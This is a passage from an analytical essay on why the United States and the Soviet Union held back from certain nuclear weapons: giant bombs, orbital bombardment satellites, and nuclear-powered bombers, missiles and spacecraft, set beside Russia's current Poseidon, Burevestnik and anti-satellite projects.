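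The record of 1962 supports the same conclusion. The United States resumed atmospheric testing that year, with no treaty or moratorium to stop it, and set off more than 30 explosions in the Pacific from April to October. Their combined yield was about 40 megatons, less than the Tsar Bomba's. Only one came near 10 megatons, and none seems to have been aimed at developing a 100-megaton weapon, although the RIPPLE shots did later figure in the Commission's plans. The laboratories may not have had a suitable device ready in time. But Seaborg had told Kennedy the previous October that a bomb could be in the stockpile within a year, and Kennedy had not asked for it.

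A defender of the treaty could answer that building an untested superbomb in 1964, though legal, would have been politically impossible because it would have defeated the purpose of the treaty the president had just signed. Foster's warning shows that officials thought this way during the negotiations. Once the treaty was in force, however, they argued in private mostly about whether the bomb was worth having.

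The best evidence is a passage Wellerstein found in Seaborg's journal, probably for 28 February 1964. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had drafted a letter asking the president to approve Project Breaker, a series of practice drops of a huge dummy bomb, on the grounds that the United States needed a weapon of that size in its stockpile. Jack Howard, a Pentagon official, had rewritten the letter and told the Commission that the Chiefs had failed to make "a good case for an offensive weapon". In his version, the main purpose of an eventual test was to learn what a giant bomb would do to the United States if somebody else used it. Seaborg worried that even this letter read as though the government had decided to build one, and the Commission noted for the record that it had not.

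The Pentagon had not settled the matter either. In April it told President Johnson that very high yields were superior against hard targets. But in June McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, asked in a memo whether the country really needed to be able to test a bomb of 50 to 100 megatons within 90 days of the treaty's collapse. He pointed out that the Defense Department had set aside no money for the very expensive tests of such a weapon's effects. Someone wrote on the memo, "My guess is we could go slower on this." Johnson appears to have put off the decision.

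The preparations went ahead anyway. Officials wanted the Soviet Union to know that the United States could resume testing at once, which it could not do in 1961. Engineers kept two casings for this purpose. The Big Test Vehicle weighed about 45,000 pounds and was shaped to fill a B-52's bomb bay. Flashback was too big to fit, so crews removed the bay doors and carried it half outside the aircraft, much as the Soviet Union had carried the Tsar Bomba. Crews practised dropping both. By 1968 staff at Sandia were suggesting that the Air Force fill the smaller casing with gasoline and drop it on Vietnam, where it would have exploded with the force of about 20 tons of TNT. In 1976 Sandia gave the special transporter to NASA, which used it for loading parachute tests for the Space Shuttle.

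This decade of readiness suggests that the United States was willing to do without the giant bomb but would reconsider if the Soviet Union left the treaty. It kept empty casings and trained crews to drop them, which it would not have done if it thought the bomb worthless, but it did not build the warhead, as it would have if it had badly wanted the bomb. The Soviet Union never left the treaty, and by the time the equipment went to NASA, the American arsenal had shifted to missiles that could not have carried such a warhead.

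Wellerstein's essay says both that the treaty effectively prevented the development of high-yield weapons and that the superpowers did not deploy them because they were harder to use and had come to symbolise how ridiculous the arms race was. Both can be true if they apply to different stages. For weapons of 50 to 100 megatons, the treaty probably prevented an American test, and it made a practical 100-megaton bomb much harder to develop. It does not explain why the stockpile had no 50-megaton bomb. The weak military case, the resources it would have taken from other programmes and the reluctance of three presidents to give the order explain that better. Without the treaty, pressure from LeMay and the Joint Chiefs might well have led to a large test in 1964 or 1965 and perhaps to a few bombs for the B-52s. A large force of them seems unlikely in any case.

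By contrast, the treaty deserves almost no credit for the end of the gigaton bombs. Livermore's prototype test was off by 1956, and the Air Force shelved the 1,000-megaton weapon in 1959 because of its fallout and the difficulty of testing it. Delivery would also have been extremely hard. Even at the best ratio of yield to weight that American designers hoped for in 1962, Gnomon would have weighed about 100 tons and Sundial about 1,000. The Big Test Vehicle, at about 22 tons, was already near the limit of what a B-52 could lift. After 1959 the idea came back only once in the known record, when scientists at Livermore raised it again in October 1961, and there is no sign that anyone senior took it up. So much of the paperwork is still secret that a later project could have escaped notice, but it would have faced the same problems.

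### Poseidon

Russia is now developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo about 20 metres long, meant to cross an ocean and destroy a coastal target. Many people have described it as the Tsar Bomba's successor. Giant torpedoes were already being discussed in the 1950s as a way to deliver warheads too heavy for missiles, and Sakharov proposed something similar after his test in 1961.

The claim that Poseidon carries 100 megatons goes back to 2015, when Russian television showed a slide about the project, then known as Status-6. The Kremlin called this an accidental leak. According to PISM's *Russia’s Status-6 Nuclear Submarine Drone (Poseidon)*, a briefing from a Polish foreign-policy institute, government-controlled media then kept discussing the weapon and showed simulated images of a 100-megaton warhead coated in cobalt to prolong the contamination. Russia has not since given an official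 figure for the yield. TASS's *Poseidon underwater vehicle’s capacity exceeds that of Sarmat missile* quotes President Vladimir Putin telling a group of soldiers in October 2025 that Poseidon's "capacity" significantly exceeded that of the Sarmat, Russia's new heavy missile. Putin did not say whether he meant explosive yield, or whether he was comparing Poseidon with a single Sarmat warhead or with the missile's full load, which will probably be up to ten.

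Recent outside estimates of Poseidon's yield are far below 100 megatons. The Nightly's *Russia tests nuclear-capable Poseidon super torpedo, Putin says* cites arms control experts who put it at two megatons. The Week's *Vladimir Putin's 'nuclear tsunami' missile* gives the same figure, citing the specialist site Naval News, which considers the 100-megaton boasts unreliable. bne IntelliNews' *Russia deploys Poseidon nuclear torpedoes and Satan II ICBMs* gives "up to two megatons". These reports are not independent measurements, and none includes a calculation. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, warn that estimates of Russian forces often circulate from one publication to the next until they look confirmed. They say only that Poseidon's yield is rumoured to be large, "possibly in the multi-megaton range". Two megatons is the best available guess, though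 a somewhat higher figure would not be surprising.

The test that Putin announced on 29 October 2025 concerned propulsion, so it did not settle the question. Liang and Karamitsu's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025) reports that a submarine launched the torpedo with a booster engine, and that its reactor then started and drove it for an unspecified time. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* (2026) cites American military intelligence as accepting that a test took place, without giving a yield. Poseidon does not seem to be in service, despite bne IntelliNews's headline. Kristensen and colleagues did not believe it was operational in March 2026. In late October, 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese article based on the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reported that trials were still under way. The submarine Khabarovsk, built to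 carry the torpedo, had been on sea trials since August, and Russian experts expected the first Poseidons to be on duty before 2030.

At two megatons, Poseidon would be more powerful than any bomb in the American arsenal but would have a twenty-fifth of the Tsar Bomba's yield. Russia would then have revived the delivery method of the 1960s, but not the yield. Russia justifies the weapon as an answer to American missile defences, which a torpedo avoids whatever the size of its warhead. The popular idea that it would drown cities under a tidal wave does not justify 100 megatons either. The Russian nuclear forces expert Pavel Podvig told Newstalk ZB that the Soviet Union studied such waves several times and concluded each time that they would not work, once calling the idea "absurd". Radioactive contamination is a more realistic threat, because an explosion at sea level would spread far more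 local fallout than the Tsar Bomba did high in the air.

Weight, one of the old objections to a giant warhead, would not by itself rule out a 100-megaton version of the Poseidon torpedo. Russian media put Poseidon's weight at 100 tonnes, and the Tsar Bomba weighed about 27, though the torpedo's reactor takes up some of the room. The 1963 treaty would allow Russia to build such a warhead but not to test it in the sea or the air, so Russian designers would have to trust a warhead larger than any ever exploded.

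## Why were nuclear weapons not stationed in orbit?

In 1961, the year of the Tsar Bomba, Khrushchev hinted at a new way to deliver such a weapon. He said the rockets that had put the first two cosmonauts into orbit could carry other loads "that can be directed to any place on earth". He was describing a bombardment satellite, a nuclear warhead that circles the Earth until, on command, a retrorocket slows it and it drops towards its target.

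*The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025) collects the arguments that supporters made for nuclear-armed satellites around 1960. Supporters said the satellites could begin an attack within minutes, would be hard to track if their orbits varied, and needed few bases or crews. Two Air Force engineers answered the objection about cost by pointing out how much the Egyptians had spent on pyramids. One journalist argued that a force safe from surprise attack would give a president time to wait out a false alarm. The arms control theorist Thomas Schelling blamed the public outcry against the satellites on "intellectual laziness" and thought they might make Khrushchev less confident of getting away with a first strike.

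In 1958, LeMay and another general asked for research on bombardment satellites to begin at once. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told them they were out of line and barred the satellites from the Air Force's plans. That year, Eisenhower's science advisers told the public that satellite bombers would be "clumsy and ineffective ways of doing a job" (quoted in Gallagher and Steinbruner, *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*). Eisenhower still allowed preliminary research, and the Air Force commissioned several orbital weapons studies, most of which remain secret.

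### Why a missile did the job better

In July 1963, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could launch one or a few nuclear-armed satellites at any time, for about $50 million each. Their secret paper, now public as the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63*, concluded that these satellites would add almost nothing to Soviet military strength. The same rockets, used as ordinary intercontinental missiles, could deliver an equally large or larger warhead more accurately.

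A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half. The planet turns more than 20 degrees in that time, so each pass crosses a different strip of ground and the satellite cannot stay above one target. The agencies calculated that the Soviet Union would have to keep 80 to 200 weapons in orbit at all times to hit 10 to 25 American targets within an hour or two. A force of 10 to 25 weapons would need several hours to attack, because each weapon could strike only when it came within a few hundred miles of a worthwhile target. A missile in a silo could reach any of those targets in about half an hour.

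Accuracy was poor too. The agencies expected half of the warheads to land within 5 to 10 nautical miles of their targets, and only after at least a year of test flights. By Leitenberg's formula, a 100-megaton warhead with a typical miss of 5 nautical miles has a lethality of about 0.9, far below the 39 needed against even a lightly hardened silo. Exploding the bomb in orbit would have avoided this problem, but the blast from 100 nautical miles up would have been negligible on the ground.

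Orbital weapons would also have been hard to control. Soviet ground stations could see a satellite at the moment it had to fire its retrorocket only if it was crossing the United States from north to south. On a south-to-north pass, it would have to rely on a timer set earlier. A satellite that lost contact would eventually fall at an unpredictable place, so designers would need a device to disable or destroy the warhead. At the lowest useful altitude, a satellite would stay up for only a week or so. The United States might also try to shoot it down, which it could do without attacking Soviet territory.

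The agencies' rough figures show what all this would cost.

| Force | Development | Initial investment | Each year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–200 weapons in orbit | $2–3 billion | $4–12 billion | $4–12 billion |
| 10–25 weapons in orbit | about $2 billion | $0.5–1.5 billion | $0.5–1.5 billion |
| 10–25 weapons on the ground, ready to launch | not given | $0.5–1.5 billion | as little as $0.1 billion |

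The Soviet Union was then spending $6 to 6.5 billion a year on all its long-range bombers and missiles. Over five years, the smaller orbiting force would have cost more than five times as much as the same number of 100-megaton missiles in hardened silos. The agencies based these figures on American experience and had no direct evidence of Soviet plans, but even with large errors in the estimates, the orbiting force would still have been more expensive.

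The agencies gave more weight to the possibility that the Soviet Union would orbit a bomb for political effect. Such a bomb would seem to threaten everyone "in a way which, logic and military technology aside, ICBMs do not", and the Soviet Union had prestige to recover after the Cuban missile crisis. But a launch would also cause resentment and might provoke a large American military programme in space. The agencies put the chance of a launch in the next year or two at less than even.

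### From tacit restraint to a treaty

Eisenhower proposed an international ban in 1960, on condition that the United Nations could verify it. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) describes how Kennedy gave up that condition. In 1962 Kennedy set up a secret committee on space negotiations, which advised against a ban. The United States could not tell whether a Soviet satellite carried a warhead without inspecting it, but inspections might let foreigners get close to American spy satellites, which belonged to an agency whose existence was secret. In July Kennedy asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection in every case, and wrote that a ban consisting only of declarations "might be in our interest".

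That September Gilpatric announced that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. He said that doing so was "just not a rational military strategy", but that the United States would follow if the Soviet Union did it. He was publicly offering mutual restraint without a formal agreement. The Joint Chiefs objected to making it a formal agreement, because orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles and the Soviet Union could develop them in secret. Kennedy overruled them on 2 October. Two weeks later, during the Cuban missile crisis, American officials raised the idea of an agreement with Soviet diplomats, who answered that the United States would first have to give up its bases in Europe and Asia.

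In the State Department's *Planning Implications for National Security of Outer Space in the 1970s*, a planning paper written from "the perspective of 1963", officials from across the government recommended keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit "so long as the USSR refrains from deploying such weapons", under "a tacit or negotiated arms control agreement". Research would continue, and if it produced an orbital weapon that radically improved the American position, the government should consider deploying it unless a binding agreement prohibited that. The planners evidently expected a treaty to rule out deployments that a tacit agreement would still allow.

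The missile crisis and the test ban made both governments more willing to make agreements. In September 1963 Igor Usachev, a Soviet diplomat, told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of demands for inspection. Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on any. Porteous credits this exchange with clearing the way for the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to offer a ban publicly on 19 September. On 17 October the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884, a non-binding call on states not to station weapons of mass destruction in space. The Soviet Union also stopped objecting to American spy satellites that year. Buono calls this "the biggest prize of all" for Washington, but attributes the change largely to the growing usefulness of the Soviet Union's own satellites.

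As a precaution, Kennedy also gave top priority in August 1963 to a system for destroying satellites with nuclear-armed rockets. The system needed 36 hours of tracking data before a launch.

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty turned the 1963 declarations into law in 1967. The American negotiators had orders to walk out if the treaty required access to satellites. The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty but warned that the United States could not verify the presence of weapons in orbit. According to *Bombs in orbit?* in The Space Review, the administration answered that one weapon "would not upset the [strategic] balance" and that a force large enough to matter would be extremely difficult to hide. The ban hardly needed inspectors because orbital bombs were so inefficient.

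### The Soviet fractional orbital system

The Soviet Union began the first of three designs for a fractional orbital bombardment system in March 1961. In 1965 it chose a version of the R-36 missile and dropped the other two designs.

An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs 600 miles or more and comes down in an arc. A fractional orbital missile enters orbit at 100 to 125 miles, and a retrorocket brings the warhead down before it completes an orbit. The low path delays detection by radar. The missile could also take the longer route around the planet and approach the United States from the south, while the American warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and England faced north. But it could carry a warhead of only 2 to 3 megatons, while the ordinary version of the same missile could carry more than 20.

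McNamara revealed the Soviet tests on 3 November 1967, less than four weeks after the Outer Space Treaty took effect. He argued that they did not violate the treaty, because the test vehicles carried no warhead and came down before completing an orbit, and because the treaty did not forbid developing weapons. Edward Welsh, who headed the staff of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, replied that an object is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to circle the Earth once, even if it comes down before doing so. State Department officials argued internally that nothing in the treaty limited its ban to full orbits, and a White House official noted that the Soviet system could clearly complete several orbits.

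The treaty's wording better supports the critics' view that a flight carrying a live warhead would have been a violation. But none of the tests is known to have carried one, so McNamara was right on that point. The administration later argued that even a nuclear-armed test would have been legal, because the treaty was meant for weapons kept in orbit. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* defends this reading as the treaty's original purpose. The magazine's other essay attributes the administration's position mainly to its need for Soviet help in finishing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This reading also suited the United States because its own nuclear-armed rockets would enter space only in wartime.

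The Soviet Union deployed 18 launchers for fractional orbital missiles from 1968. The missiles lost their main advantage in the early 1970s, when the United States put up infrared satellites that could detect a launch whichever way the missile was heading. The ABM Treaty also left few American defences for them to avoid. The 1979 SALT II treaty banned such missiles, and an attached understanding required the Soviet Union to dismantle 12 of the launchers and let it convert the other six for testing. The Soviet Union took the missiles out of service by early 1983, while both sides were still respecting the unratified treaty. The missiles had already been losing their value for a decade, so SALT II probably explains the timing of their retirement better than the reason for it.

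Interest in fractional orbital weapons has since returned. In 2018 Putin showed an animation of the Sarmat missile reaching its target by a southern route, and in 2021 China sent a nuclear-capable glide vehicle on a fractional orbital flight, which it described as a test of a reusable spacecraft. By then the United States had left the ABM Treaty and built new missile defences, which again gave its rivals a reason to seek routes around them. The Outer Space Treaty, as interpreted in 1967, does not ban such weapons, and neither does any other treaty now in force.

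### Did the agreement cause the restraint?

For bombardment satellites, the agreement mostly formalised a decision that each side had already made on its own. Quarles ruled the satellites out of American plans two years before Eisenhower proposed a ban. In 1963 the American agencies found no Soviet programme to build them, and the Soviet projects revealed since were for fractional orbits. Those projects continued despite the resolution, which the Soviet Union voted for two years before choosing its final design.

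Internal papers support this reading. Gilpatric's public case against orbital weapons closely matched the secret estimate of the following July, whereas McNamara's public indifference to giant bombs had contradicted his own secret requirement for one. Officials did keep quiet about how much they wanted to protect their spy satellites, which gave them a reason to seek an agreement but not to forgo orbital weapons.

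Tacit restraint is harder to judge, because neither side ever tested it. American policy depended on Soviet behaviour, but a Soviet launch would have given the United States no military reason to copy it. The United States might still have copied it for prestige, just as the Soviet announcements of 1961 revived American interest in giant bombs. The most plausible effect of the 1963 resolution was to make a launch for show more embarrassing. The treaty had a clearer effect on a weapon with a possible military use. When newspapers reported in 1967 that the Pentagon was considering nuclear-armed missile interceptors in orbit, State Department lawyers concluded that Article IV forbade them.

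### A different use for a bomb in orbit

Since 2024 the United States has accused Russia of developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon to destroy other satellites. The effect of such a weapon is known from Starfish Prime, an American test in July 1962 that detonated a 1.4-megaton warhead about 250 miles above the Pacific. The explosion damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. Some failed because it had filled their orbits with trapped radiation. The United States lost interest in nuclear anti-satellite weapons partly because they would also wreck its own satellites.

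Russia may weigh that drawback differently. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), Soviet and Russian planners have treated the destruction of American satellites as part of fighting a nuclear war. About 15,800 satellites are now working, many of them commercial models with little protection against radiation. A US Defense Intelligence Agency report warns that a nuclear space weapon could rapidly disable or degrade thousands of satellites, according to David's *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (2026).

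An unverified ban was acceptable in 1967 because a single bombardment satellite did not matter and a useful force of them would have been too large to hide. One of Kennedy's advisers had remarked that there would be reason to worry if 100 to 500 objects appeared in orbit. An anti-satellite bomb undermines this argument, because just one could do enormous damage and would be hard to find among the tens of thousands of objects now in orbit.

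On 23 November 2026, three German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch such a satellite, called Sputnik-S, by the end of the year. They said it had been sitting fully built near Moscow for several years and could be launched within 60 days. Lewis (2026) points out in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December* that the stories vary between saying Russia "could" launch it and "apparently plans" to, and don't convey how confident the original warnings were. Russia's embassy in Berlin called the reports propaganda. Podvig, the expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Cole (2026) in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* that he did not think there was evidence of Russia "putting anything nuclear in orbit".

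The evidence that Russia is developing the weapon is much stronger than the evidence that a launch is imminent. If the German reports about the storage are right, Russia has so far kept the weapon out of orbit, as the treaty requires. Nobody outside the Russian government can say whether the treaty is the reason. But the revival fits the older history, because interest in orbital nuclear weapons returned when there was a new target for them. This suggests that the lack of a good use had been the main restraint.

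The treaty has no procedure for checking what a satellite carries. Porteous argues that the remaining obstacle is political, and proposes advance notice of nuclear payloads and agreed rules for inspecting satellites at close range with sensors that would reveal a warhead but no other secrets. She is probably too confident about the technology. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so an inspecting satellite would have to come very close, and a state hiding a warhead could refuse to cooperate or move its satellite away. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* (Cotterell, 2026) describes a joint report by three think tanks that calls verification "feasible" but expects slow progress. The report's options include inspection before launch, when a warhead is much easier to find.

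Russian cooperation looks unlikely. In 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed Article IV, and it has now told the United Nations that it will no longer report its military satellites (Gohd, 2026, *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*). The most promising opportunity for cooperation is a dialogue on nuclear risks that the Chinese, Russian and American presidents agreed to in November. But Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has two sentences on the topic and does not mention space.

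## Why were nuclear-powered bombers, missiles and spaceships cancelled?

Between 1946 and 1965 the United States spent about $1.3 billion on a nuclear-powered bomber, cruise missile and spaceship, none of which flew under nuclear power. The bomber took almost four-fifths of the money, but nobody built a prototype. The government cancelled the missile less than six weeks after its reactor passed a full-power test. The spaceship cost only $10 million, but its designers could not find an agency willing to keep funding it.

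### The nuclear-powered bomber

In an ordinary jet engine, burning fuel heats compressed air, which drives a turbine and rushes out of the back. A nuclear reactor can heat the air instead, and it uses so little fuel that a bomber could fly for days. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* (2024) describes two versions. General Electric's sent the air straight through the reactor, while Pratt & Whitney's, which progressed more slowly, used liquid metal to carry the heat from the reactor to the air.

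The Air Force insisted in 1947 that it could demonstrate nuclear flight within five years. Robert Oppenheimer and other physicists thought this claim was close to lunacy. In 1948 a panel of experts called the Lexington Project predicted that the work would take at least fifteen years and a billion dollars, by which time guided missiles might have made the bomber obsolete. The panel also expected crashes, and warned that a crash site would be uninhabitable. But it saw "a strong probability" that some version would fly, and the Air Force emphasized that prediction over the others.

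General Electric first ran a jet engine on a reactor's heat alone on 30 December 1955, in the Idaho desert. The assembly weighed 80 tons and travelled by rail, since the engineers had not yet tried to make it light. It gave off more gamma radiation than they expected, so an aircraft would need more shielding.

Shielding the crew of a nuclear-powered bomber was a severe problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964) puts the shielding's weight at more than 100,000 pounds. That is about a sixth of the minimum weight designers expected for the whole aircraft, 600,000 pounds.

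A later reactor, with shielding more like an aircraft's, ran two jet engines at once, and in December 1960 it started them without any chemical fuel. Two years earlier, the Atomic Energy Commission had ruled out flights from Idaho by deciding that test flights must leave from an island or a coast and stay over the ocean. Builders in Idaho still finished an $8 million hangar in July 1959, but no aircraft ever used it. In Ohio, General Electric built a mock-up of a cabin for a crew of five, and dietitians planned five days of meals.

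The programme's aims kept shifting as supporters and critics took turns in control. GAO's *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963), by Congress's auditors, records "frequent changes in emphasis". By 1961 the bomber's supporters on Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy mainly wanted to fly a nuclear plane before the Soviet Union did, though they knew the slow aircraft proposed for 1963 would be useless in combat. Herbert York, who ran research at the Pentagon from 1958 to 1961, recalled in *Race to Oblivion* (1970) that a magazine had added to the pressure by falsely reporting that a Soviet nuclear bomber was already flying.

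Kennedy cancelled the nuclear aircraft programme on 28 March 1961, when he also gave up plans for a fleet of B-70 supersonic bombers. He said that after nearly 15 years and about a billion dollars, the prospect of a militarily useful nuclear aircraft was "still very remote". General Electric's review, which the University of Wisconsin quotes, disputed this forecast and blamed the lack of "a specific military requirement" for the plane.

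The company had an interest in defending its engine, but its argument had some merit. Supporters were asking for almost $200 million more to fly a plane with no military use, and the range and accuracy of missiles had improved greatly, as the Lexington panel had thought they might. Charles Wilson, Eisenhower's first defence secretary, said that even if everything had worked out, "it still would have been a bum airplane". But the bomber's cancellation doesn't show whether lack of military use alone would have ended the project, because the engineering had also fallen short. With a much lighter shield, the plane might have been fast enough to be worth having.

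### Project Pluto

Pluto was a cruise missile with no crew, so it avoided the bomber's worst problem. It needed only a few thousand pounds of shielding, to protect its electronics and payload. Its engine was a ramjet, which has no compressor and relies on its own speed to force air in at the front. A reactor would heat the air, which would then shoot out of the back. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a missile that would fly at three times the speed of sound, about 2,300 miles an hour, as low as 500 feet. It could fly for at least 24 hours and carry more than 50,000 pounds of nuclear weapons to drop along the way.

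The reactor had to run at 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit or more in a stream of hot air. That was too hot for the metals used in other reactors, and the air would eat away graphite. The engineers chose beryllium oxide, a brittle ceramic, and had to work out how to hold it together through hours of violent shaking. The ceramic also let radioactive particles escape into the exhaust.

The first version of Project Pluto's nuclear ramjet ran for a few seconds on 14 May 1961, according to the US Energy Department's *Project Pluto Studied Nuclear Ramjet Propulsion*. A later version, Tory II-C, ran at full power in Nevada on 22 May 1964. It was 8.5 feet long and 4.7 feet across. It produced 513 megawatts and the equivalent of 35,000 pounds of thrust, according to *The flying crowbar*, an article in *Air and Space Smithsonian*.

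On 1 July the Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force cancelled Pluto, after spending $260 million. The successful test had contributed to the decision. Theodore Merkle, who led the work at Livermore, had said in 1958 that the engine could be built with existing knowledge: "It is just a question of do you want it or not?" By 1964 there was little left to prove in ground tests, and the next step was a series of test flights costing $200 million to $500 million. The Defense Department did not want to commit to that and preferred to keep the technology progressing for about $20 million a year.

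Congress rejected this. The Joint Committee, which had long supported Pluto, told the department to decide within a year whether to fly it or end the programme. In June the House Appropriations Committee went further and said it saw no reason for more testing, since the military had no requirement for the engine and the May test had amply shown that it worked. It left $1 million to mothball the project until someone had a use for it.

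McNamara could have issued a requirement but did not believe there was one. He expected the Minuteman and Polaris missiles to be safe from attack for many years, and he generally called new weapons to back them up wasteful. Pluto would also have been slower, taking more than two hours to fly 5,500 miles, while a ballistic missile could reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour.

The magazine thought Pluto was a bargain, estimating that 100 of the missiles would cost less than $1 billion and have as much striking power as 60 Polaris submarines. It was writing for Air Force supporters, and it admitted that such comparisons were risky with so little detailed information. Even if the estimate was right, it did not address McNamara's objection that the country already had enough striking power.

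Later accounts give other reasons for cancelling Pluto. A National Nuclear Security Administration fact sheet (2013) says people in the military worried that the missile would endanger American allies, because it would "deafen, flatten, and irradiate" the people beneath it before it dropped any bombs. Chapman University's *Project Pluto* adds that officials considered it too provocative. Military Wiki's *Project Pluto* says they expected the Soviet Union to build a copy, and there was no known defence against one.

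These concerns are plausible but harder to document. The 1964 article, published on the day of the cancellation, doesn't mention the allies or the danger of a Soviet copy, and it presents the lack of a defence against Pluto as a selling point. The magazine favoured Pluto, so it may have left these concerns out. Even if officials feared a Soviet copy, the cancellation was not tacit restraint, because it was unconditional.

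Test flights would have been a problem in any case. Each Pluto missile was to fly once and end up either in an enemy target or at the bottom of the sea, so every test would have sent an almost unshielded reactor through the air at very high speed and then left it, intensely radioactive, in the ocean. The magazine reported that the exhaust would not endanger people on the ground because the particles would spread over a large area, but it gave no measurements.

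In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas lists nuclear ramjet missiles among the weapons that the United States gave up over "concerns over risks and treaty commitments". He also lists space-based missile defences, and treaties probably mattered more for those. The 1963 test ban did not apply to Pluto, the ramjet missile project, because its engine did not produce a nuclear explosion. No treaty figured in the arguments about Pluto in Congress.

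Of the three American projects, Pluto is the clearest case of one cancelled for lack of a use. The people who cancelled it did so after its hardest component had worked, and they cited that success as a reason to stop funding it, although the complete missile might still have failed in flight.

### Project Orion

Orion was a spaceship that would throw nuclear bombs out behind it and ride the explosions. The physicist Freeman Dyson (1965), in *Death of a Project*, explains why anyone would want such a thing. A rocket moves forward by throwing material backwards, and the faster the material leaves, the less of it the rocket needs. If the exhaust speed is *V* and the mission requires a total change of speed Δ*v*, the weight at the start, compared with the weight at the end, is

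$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = e^{\Delta v / V}$$

Each additional *V* of speed that a mission requires therefore multiplies the rocket's starting weight by about 2.7, which Dyson rounds to 3. The engine has to withstand the heat of its own exhaust, which limits *V* to about 4 kilometres per second for chemical rockets and 8 for reactor-powered ones. For a mission that required 24 kilometres per second, a chemical rocket would have to start out about 400 times as heavy as it finished, and a reactor-powered one about 20 times.

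Orion avoided this limit because its bombs would explode outside the ship. The debris would touch the ship too briefly to do more than superficial damage, and shock absorbers would soften each push. Designers worked out detailed plans for a ship that could carry eight people and 100 tons to Mars and back.

Orion came closest to flying in 1959, when the team tested 300-pound models with chemical explosives. The San Diego Reader's *The amazing San Diego atomic put-put rocket* reports that the charges were packed into coffee cans, the first two models broke up, and the third rose 100 feet and came down safely by parachute. The team never tested the design with a nuclear explosion. Dyson wrote that nobody had seriously challenged the project's technical findings, but few people could have, because the basic facts were secret until October 1964. Orion is therefore much weaker evidence than Pluto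 about what happens to a machine that works.

General Atomic, a private company, began work on Orion in 1958 and soon won a contract from the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA. When ARPA dropped Orion in 1960, the project's leader, Theodore Taylor, turned to the Air Force, which could legally pay only for projects with a direct military purpose. Each year, Air Force officials who privately liked the idea of exploring the planets had to ask McNamara for more money on military grounds. McNamara and his research chief, Harold Brown, could see that the military uses were, in Dyson's words, "either spurious or positively undesirable", and refused.

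NASA showed no interest at first but paid for a small study in 1963. In 1964 the Air Force said it would continue only if NASA made a serious contribution. NASA decided against it that December, and the project ended the following month.

Dyson held four groups responsible for Orion's cancellation, though he thought each had acted from good motives. The Defense Department was trying to stop the Air Force from spending heavily on projects of doubtful military value, such as the nuclear bomber. NASA's leaders needed to keep the space programme popular, and any official who considered Orion would picture all its bombs exploding at once and destroying half of Florida. The test ban's promoters, including the president's science advisers, saw Orion as another military project that would carry the arms race into space. Most scientists had no interest in rocket engines, and a researcher whom NASA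 had just refused a half-million-dollar telescope was unlikely to campaign for a spaceship costing billions.

The test ban was a more serious obstacle to Orion than to the giant bombs, because Orion could not travel without setting off nuclear explosions in space. But ARPA had dropped Orion, and NASA had turned Taylor away, years before the treaty was signed. NASA first funded Orion in the year of the treaty, so the ban did not immediately deter the agency. Either the treaty or the lack of a sponsor with an urgent reason to go to Mars would probably have been enough to stop Orion. Even with such a sponsor, the project would have needed an exemption from the treaty.

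Dyson's essay is a disappointed participant's account, and it omits his own support for the treaty. He wrote that about all the treaty's promoters had in common was "a total unconcern for the welfare of Project Orion". But Dyson cared about the project more than almost anyone, and in an interview in Retro Report's *Freeman Dyson*, he recalled turning against nuclear testing and giving evidence to the Senate in favour of the treaty, "which meant death to Orion".

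Orion had a potential use, since it promised to do something no other vehicle could, but no agency with enough money wanted to send people to the planets. Dyson conceded that the designs showed only that Orion would be the quickest and cheapest way to get to Mars, not that the trip was worthwhile.

### Burevestnik

Russia revived the nuclear-powered cruise missile more than fifty years after Pluto, when Putin announced Burevestnik ("storm petrel") in March 2018 as a weapon with practically unlimited range. Its engine works on the same principle as General Electric's. Newdick (2026), in *Here Is How Russia’s Skyfall Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Actually Works*, reports that researchers think the missile almost certainly passes air directly through the reactor and sheds radioactive material throughout its flight.

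By 2019 American intelligence and Western analysts had counted at least 13 tests of the Burevestnik and considered only two even partly successful, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). That August an explosion near the Nyonoksa test site killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company, and briefly raised radiation levels in the city of Severodvinsk. The Barents Observer's *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (2026) reports that the explosion happened on a barge, shortly after a crew had recovered a reactor from the seabed. Russia then moved the tests to Novaya Zemlya, where the Soviet Union had exploded the Tsar Bomba. In October 2023 Putin claimed a success. Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) reports his claim along with the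 doubts of many Western experts.

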